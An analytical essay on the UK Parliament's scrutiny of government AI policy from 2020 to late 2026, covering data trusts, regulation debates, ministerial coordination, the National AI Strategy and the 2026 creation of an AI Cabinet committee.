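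The figures show little hostility, and a better narrative might well persuade some of the undecided. But Kind's evidence suggested that people wanted outside oversight as well as a better explanation. Lord Evans, who had chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life's inquiry into AI, made much the same point in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), warning that public services could lose the benefits of AI if weak regulation undermined trust.

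The committee asked the Government to "lead the way" in actively explaining how it used data. It thought ministers underestimated people's understanding of when sharing data was acceptable, and wanted the public to know enough to challenge organisations that used AI unethically. DCMS replied that the National Data Strategy would help people become "responsible data citizens", and cited research into people's lack of vocabulary for discussing their data. The reply was largely about educating the public rather than explaining the Government's own use of data.

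Ministers soon had a chance to do better, when the NHS announced in May 2021 that it would begin collecting patient records from every GP practice in England for planning and research. Many people first heard of the scheme from critics in the press. More than a million opted out in June alone, and in July the Government postponed the collection indefinitely. People tend to support the use of data for medical research, so poor communication probably caused much of the opposition.

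### Sharing data through a trust

At the hearings, the Bishop of Oxford had asked whether the UK had the right balance between privacy and the public good. Kind thought this was a false choice. During the pandemic, people had been happy for researchers to use their data but wanted guarantees, and researchers had struggled more with missing data, incompatible systems and companies that would not share. Taylor partly agreed, but said it was wrong to pretend there was no trade-off. A data trust was one way to reduce the trade-off.

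Solloway explained how a data trust works. Several organisations whose data would be more useful combined let an independent institution, the trust, decide who may use the data and on what terms, for a purpose they have agreed in advance. The trustees have a legally binding duty to make those decisions for the benefit of a particular group. The organisations that supply the data and those that want to use it may have some say in the decisions or none, but they cannot dominate them. A supermarket might then contribute figures on its food waste without handing them to a rival, because the trustees could let researchers study the combined figures and refuse access to everyone else.

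In early 2019, the Office for AI and Innovate UK, the Government's innovation agency, had funded three pilots on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city services in London. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes data sharing, led them. The project found that trust law did not suit data trusts, despite their name. A legal trust is a way of holding property for someone else's benefit, and English law does not clearly treat data as property. The project's lawyers thought that a contract or a company could impose the same duties on the people in charge. A more complicated arrangement was more likely to need a company, especially if its members and purpose might change.

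The pilots cleared up a legal question and produced designs for possible trusts, but they did not show that a trust could run for years or that competitors would join it. Dinenage said that businesses had real worries about commercial confidentiality and that ministers were "very happy" for the Open Data Institute to take the work forward. The committee wanted the Government itself to move faster and to develop and deploy data trusts as Hall and Pesenti had proposed in 2017.

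The Government offered more preparatory work. The AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute were about to publish a study of legal structures, and DCMS had a £2.6 million project to model how data trusts and other methods could help companies share data to detect online harms. These steps were sensible, but more than three years after the Hall-Pesenti review, ministers did not commit to opening a working trust. In 2024 Labour instead promised a National Data Library to make better use of data the state already holds. The library may serve researchers well, but it does less to address Kind's complaint that the most valuable data belongs to a few large, mostly American companies.

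### From sector-led regulation to calls for an AI bill

The sector-led approach became formal policy in March 2023, when the Government published a white paper (a statement of policy plans) on AI regulation. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. This was the nearest the Government came to the cross-sector code of 2018. Both cover fairness and intelligibility, and the white paper improved on the code by adding redress. But its principles were addressed to regulators and had no legal force, so a developer whose work fell outside every regulator's remit had no new obligations.

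Another Lords committee examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and reported in February 2024. Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, noted that the committee criticised the Government for focusing too much on AI safety and missing opportunities. The committee wanted support for innovation alongside robust regulatory oversight. Lord Holmes, a member of the original AI committee, had already gone further by introducing a private member's bill to create an AI authority. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament closed for the general election. The new Labour Government promised that July to legislate on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill more than two years later.

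The strongest parliamentary challenge to the 2020 consensus came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It had heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

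UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the committee's reasons for wanting new legislation. British law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls more on the user than on the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it if the risks are too great, and developers work with the Government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to. The committee therefore wanted a bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for others that posed a high risk to human rights, and give duties to everyone in the supply chain. A single AI regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches. Low-risk systems would face lighter rules.

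This goes well beyond what Kind requested in 2020, but it is based on the same worry that systems reach the public unchecked. It also identifies a weakness in sector-led regulation that mattered less then. One general-purpose model can now serve banks, hospitals and employers. A financial regulator can question the bank, but it has little power over the company that built the model, and the bank may know too little about the model to answer. Specialist regulators would still be the best judges of how the model is used in their own fields, but they are badly placed to supervise its design, which is the stronger argument for a new body.

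Ministers have not accepted it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the Government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Government's response to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, as Gratton had argued six years earlier.

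Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is separate from the Lords committee of the same name. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. Business Quarter reported that when Burnham was asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first.

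Waiting for an international agreement has one advantage, since the leading developers work in many countries and would find a common set of rules easier to follow. But Burnham hopes to reach agreement at a summit in November 2027 and has acknowledged that governments may need to act sooner. His main concern is advanced AI that could improve itself without human direction. An agreement on that would not necessarily help a worker whom an algorithm had wrongly singled out for discipline. A domestic bill might help, but the Government has set no timetable for one.

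## Who should direct AI policy, and the report's influence on strategy

In the autumn of 2020 no single minister was in charge of AI. DCMS and BEIS shared responsibility for its use in the wider economy, and the Government Digital Service, a part of the Cabinet Office that builds and sets standards for online public services, was supposed to spread its use across government departments. Solloway, one of the ministers responsible, brought a grid of who did what to the hearing because she had been "not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript.

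### Coordination "must start at the top"

The peers accepted that the Government knew its many AI bodies needed coordinating. But according to CMS's commentary on the report, they wanted this done at a more influential level, such as by ministers. Clement-Jones said in the House of Lords announcement that coordination "must start at the top".

The peers therefore asked for a Cabinet committee, a standing group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole Government. The Office for AI could advise departments and carry messages between them, but it could not overrule them. A committee of ministers could settle a dispute if, for example, the Home Office wanted to expand facial recognition and DCMS wanted tighter rules first.

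The new committee would set the direction of AI policy and oversee how national and local government used data and technology. Its first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. The strategy would cover what society needed to do "to take advantage of AI rather than be taken advantage of by it", and whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

The Government was still creating bodies with a role in AI policy, and in the second session Clement-Jones asked where the recently formed Regulatory Horizons Council fitted in. McDougall replied that it was early days. Taylor said that the council looked at the rules for all new technologies, from 3D printing to genetic engineering, while the CDEI dealt only with AI but also looked at how organisations governed it internally. Their work overlapped on AI regulation, and Taylor said they were trying not to duplicate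 each other or work against each other.

Kind's evidence, in the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript of that session, explains why the peers included local government. The Ada Lovelace Institute had studied councils' use of algorithms and found a "disconnect" between councils and Whitehall. Central government adopted principles and issued standards, but councils lacked the money and staff to put them into practice and felt they got too little guidance. Taylor agreed that practice varied widely. The CDEI was working with Bristol, but public bodies were still learning how to judge basic questions, such as whether a use of data was in the public interest.

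Gratton found this "slightly disappointing" and promised to look into it. She pointed out that councils could already buy AI through a new government marketplace for both new and experienced buyers. That would help a council choose a supplier, but not check a system after buying it. A Cabinet committee could have brought together the ministers responsible for AI and those responsible for local government and its funding, though it would not have hired staff for councils.

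The peers also wanted a Chief Data Officer. In 2017 the Government had promised to appoint one by 2020. In a notice published by Wired-Gov in September 2019, a parliamentary committee described the leadership of government data projects as "fragmented and unclear". DCMS was responsible for data policy and the Government Digital Service for data standards. The core members of the board meant to oversee data across government were permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, but only two of the 18 people at its latest meeting held that rank.

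By December 2020 the Government had taken no steps to recruit anyone. The peers wanted it to start immediately, and to make the new officer responsible for championing AI in public services and for the safe use of public data.

### The case for sharing responsibility

Ministers defended the existing arrangement. Baroness Rock asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI. Dinenage, who was in her sixth government department, replied that if one person in one department were responsible for everything, the others might "slightly disengage". She said AI would affect every part of government, so every department needed to feel that it owned the policy.

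Dinenage gave the example of a strategy for people who care for relatives, which she had published as a health minister. The Department of Health's first draft left out children who were carers, because they were the education department's concern, and carers who claimed benefits, because they were the welfare department's. She brought the departments together, and seven ministers signed the final version. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister that he had heard.

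There are good reasons to leave AI policy to individual departments. The people who understand hospitals, schools and courts work in the departments that run them, and those departments control the budgets. A minister for AI with no budget of her own would depend on their cooperation, and they could easily treat AI as her job and not theirs. In their reply to the report, ministers gave the example of NHSX in the health service.

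Witnesses also thought coordination was going fairly well. Gratton said departments were "joining up really well" and the Office for AI gave officials one place to go for advice. McDougall said "so far, so good". Taylor said the regulators and advisory bodies talked to one another regularly.

But Dinenage was answering a question about a single minister, and the peers later recommended a Cabinet committee. Under a committee, each department keeps its responsibilities and its minister takes part in decisions, so departments have less reason to disengage. The carers strategy arguably supports this idea, since it improved once several ministers had to agree on it.

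The evidence on coordination was also mostly about whether people talked to each other. When Clement-Jones asked whether departments needed to do more to comply with the Government's own ethics framework and procurement guidelines, Gratton said both were fairly new and it "remains to be seen". Taylor was content with how the bodies worked together but still saw "a real benefit from greater co-ordination" through national leadership and clear objectives. He thought the centre should set the direction on cross-sector questions such as digital identity and data trusts.

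### What ministers replied

In the February 2021 reply, DCMS defended the division of duties, writing that shared responsibility would spread the benefits of AI across government. Ministers did not commit to a Cabinet committee, leaving the question to a national strategy that they had not yet agreed to write. They wrote that they were "currently considering" the AI Council's recommendation of such a strategy, and that the strategy would cover governance, including at the level of Cabinet committees. The peers had wanted the committee to come first and commission the strategy.

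On the Chief Data Officer, ministers pointed to three appointments announced on 12 January. Paul Willmott would chair a new Central Digital and Data Office, Joanna Davinson would be its executive director, and Tom Read would run the Government Digital Service. The three were reviewing the Government's whole digital and data programme, including who should be accountable for its work on data. A central office and three senior leaders might achieve more than a single Chief Data Officer, but ministers did not say which of the three, if any, would be the AI champion the peers had asked for.

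Law firms disagreed about what the reply meant. Wiggin reported that the Government would not commission a five-year strategy or appoint a Chief Data Officer. Slaughter and May instead titled its piece *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI*. Technology's Legal Edge's *No room for complacency* (2021) was the most hopeful, and emphasised that ministers were now considering a national strategy across departments.

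The text supports Slaughter and May on the strategy and the Cabinet committee, because ministers neither accepted nor rejected either proposal. Wiggin was right in substance about the Chief Data Officer, because ministers offered three other appointments instead, without explicitly refusing the one requested. Wiggin's reading on the strategy soon proved partly wrong. In March 2021 Oliver Dowden, the Digital Secretary, announced that the Government would publish a strategy.

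### The National AI Strategy

The Government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021. Lord Parkinson later set out its three objectives in a Lords debate (Hansard, 2022). The Government would invest in the long-term needs of AI research and industry, help the whole economy adopt AI so that every sector and region benefited, and govern AI in a way that encouraged innovation while protecting the public.

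The strategy gave the peers much of the substance they wanted. They had asked for a plan to prepare society for AI, and the second and third objectives at least moved in that direction. But a review of the existing bodies was not among the objectives. The strategy reopened the question of sector-led regulation but left the answer to a later white paper. No Cabinet committee on AI had commissioned the strategy, and officials in the Office for AI oversaw its delivery. The closest body to the one the peers had proposed was the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of ministers that Boris Johnson set up in June 2021 and chaired, but it covered all of science and technology.

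The strategy was also meant to last ten years instead of five. A longer plan suits research and computing infrastructure, which take years to produce results. But AI changes quickly, and a five-year strategy would have required ministers to replace it by 2026. In January 2025, less than four years into the strategy, a Labour Government published its own AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations.

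The Government published its AI strategy in 2021, nine months after the peers' report, but the AI Council's AI Roadmap probably influenced it more. The Roadmap, published on 6 January 2021, 19 days after the peers reported, also called for a national strategy. It made recommendations on research and innovation, on skills and diversity, and on data, infrastructure and public trust, with further proposals for health, climate and defence.

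The Council had drafted the Roadmap by the time of the October hearings, so it had not taken the idea from the peers' report. Even in their formal reply to the peers, ministers wrote that they were considering the Council's recommendation, not the peers' own. The Council was the Government's chosen adviser, and its Roadmap was much more detailed about what a strategy should contain. But Hall sat on the Council and also gave evidence to the peers, so the two groups may well have influenced each other before either published.

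The report probably made the strategy a little harder for ministers to refuse. It added cross-party support to advice they were already receiving, and the follow-up procedure obliged them to state in writing that they were considering it. But ministers adopted none of the proposals that would have changed how the Government made decisions: the Cabinet committee, the five-year term and the review of existing bodies.

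### The debate of May 2022

The government already had an AI strategy when the Lords debated the report. Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" and praised the Office for AI and its outgoing director, Sana Khareghani. He also thought the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance had made "great strides" in building expertise on AI. But he saw too little progress on data trusts and called the overall evidence of success "clearly mixed".

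He still wanted a mechanism for coordination and compliance "at the highest level". The Government had published an ethics framework for automated decisions and a transparency standard, but he saw nothing that made central or local government comply with either. He said the Home Office seemed to be "a law unto itself". The Bishop of Oxford agreed that there was no robust coordinating body. Baroness Merron, for Labour, said that the plan had to come "from the heart of government", and asked how well the strategy had so far brought departments together.

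A government that buys a great deal of AI can set conditions for its suppliers through public procurement. Lord Evans wanted ministers to use that spending to encourage companies to build systems whose decisions could be explained. Clement-Jones complained that the Procurement Bill, which the main chamber was debating at the same time, contained nothing corresponding to the Government's own AI guidelines. Lord Parkinson answered that the guidelines were already in use through the AI marketplace, but he did not say that buyers would have to follow them. He added that the bill would make public buying simpler and more flexible.

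Funding was another concern. Lord Bilimoria, president of the Confederation of British Industry, said that the UK spent 1.7% of its national income on research and development, against 3.1% in Germany and 3.2% in the United States. Clement-Jones thought that British investors were too cautious about backing later-stage AI companies, and suggested a tax credit like the one for films. Parkinson replied that the UK ranked third in the world for AI investment and attracted twice as much venture capital as France and Germany combined. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the country was failing, but it did not address Clement-Jones's comparison with Silicon Valley.

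Parkinson deferred Merron's question about coordination to a forthcoming action plan and did not discuss the Cabinet committee. He also did not answer Bilimoria's question about why DCMS was responsible for digital policy when BEIS was responsible for business. Clement-Jones thanked him for an elegant reply on a subject that involved so many departments, but said that members would always want "stronger meat".

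Lord St John had asked how the strategy would stay relevant and remain a priority when circumstances changed, and he did not get an answer either. The political circumstances soon changed. Johnson announced his resignation in July 2022, the month the action plan appeared, and by the end of October the country had its third Prime Minister of the year.

### From the AI Council to a Cabinet committee

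In February 2023, Rishi Sunak's Government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over responsibility for AI policy from DCMS and BEIS. This ended the split between departments that Bilimoria had questioned. The Office for AI moved into DSIT and later lost its separate identity. The Government disbanded the AI Council in 2023, as it turned its attention to the most advanced models and to the body that tests them, now called the AI Security Institute. From that year, a junior minister also had AI in his title.

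The Government also appointed a Chief Data Officer, well after the original deadline. By 2024 Craig Suckling held the post in the Central Digital and Data Office, so the three appointments of 2021 had not removed the need for the role. The Government merged that office into the Government Digital Service in January 2025.

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, on his first full day as Prime Minister, when the department was less than three and a half years old. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out who took over its work, and the table compares the new division of duties with the one ministers defended in 2021.

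| Responsibility | February 2021 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DCMS and BEIS | Cabinet Office |
| Use of AI in the civil service | Government Digital Service, answering to a Cabinet Office minister | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Science and innovation | BEIS | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Testing of advanced AI models | No dedicated body | AI Security Institute, under the Cabinet Office |

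Dinenage had concluded that every department should share responsibility for AI because it is part of everything government does. The new Government started from the same premise, but Burnham decided that the centre should lead. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, found only "a superficial logic" in this and objected that the changes spread responsibility for AI across four departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought that DSIT had sensibly brought related policies together and that most of the changes restored earlier arrangements.

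Both criticisms are persuasive on science and digital services, but Burnham's arrangement for AI strategy is more centralised than the one the peers criticised. The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes an AI Taskforce that directs and carries out the strategy from the office that serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit with a clear line to the Prime Minister, but its own reporting lines are less clear. Lord Vallance, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it, and the Taskforce reports to him and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service.

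Narayan also attends Cabinet, so the country has something close to the dedicated minister that Rock had asked about. Burnham said this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Prime Minister was assessing his own decision within months of making it, and his comment does not show whether other departments have become more engaged or, as Dinenage feared, have left the subject to Narayan.

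The Cabinet committee followed on 30 November 2026, almost six years after the peers had asked for one. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would chair it and that it would "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Having the Prime Minister as chair gives the committee the authority the peers intended, provided he has time to hold meetings.

There is no sign that the committee's report led to Burnham's intervention. His office did not mention the report in the announcement, and he gave more recent reasons for acting. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported his warning to MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". In the transcript published by Byrne (2026) as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister attributed his intervention to the AI Security Institute, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, some of which were worried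 about the pace of development. The institute had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that November than in the previous six months combined.

The peers had worried that departments and councils were using AI without anyone directing them. Burnham's office did not ask the new committee for a five-year strategy or a review of the existing bodies, and did not mention councils' use of AI among the committee's tasks.
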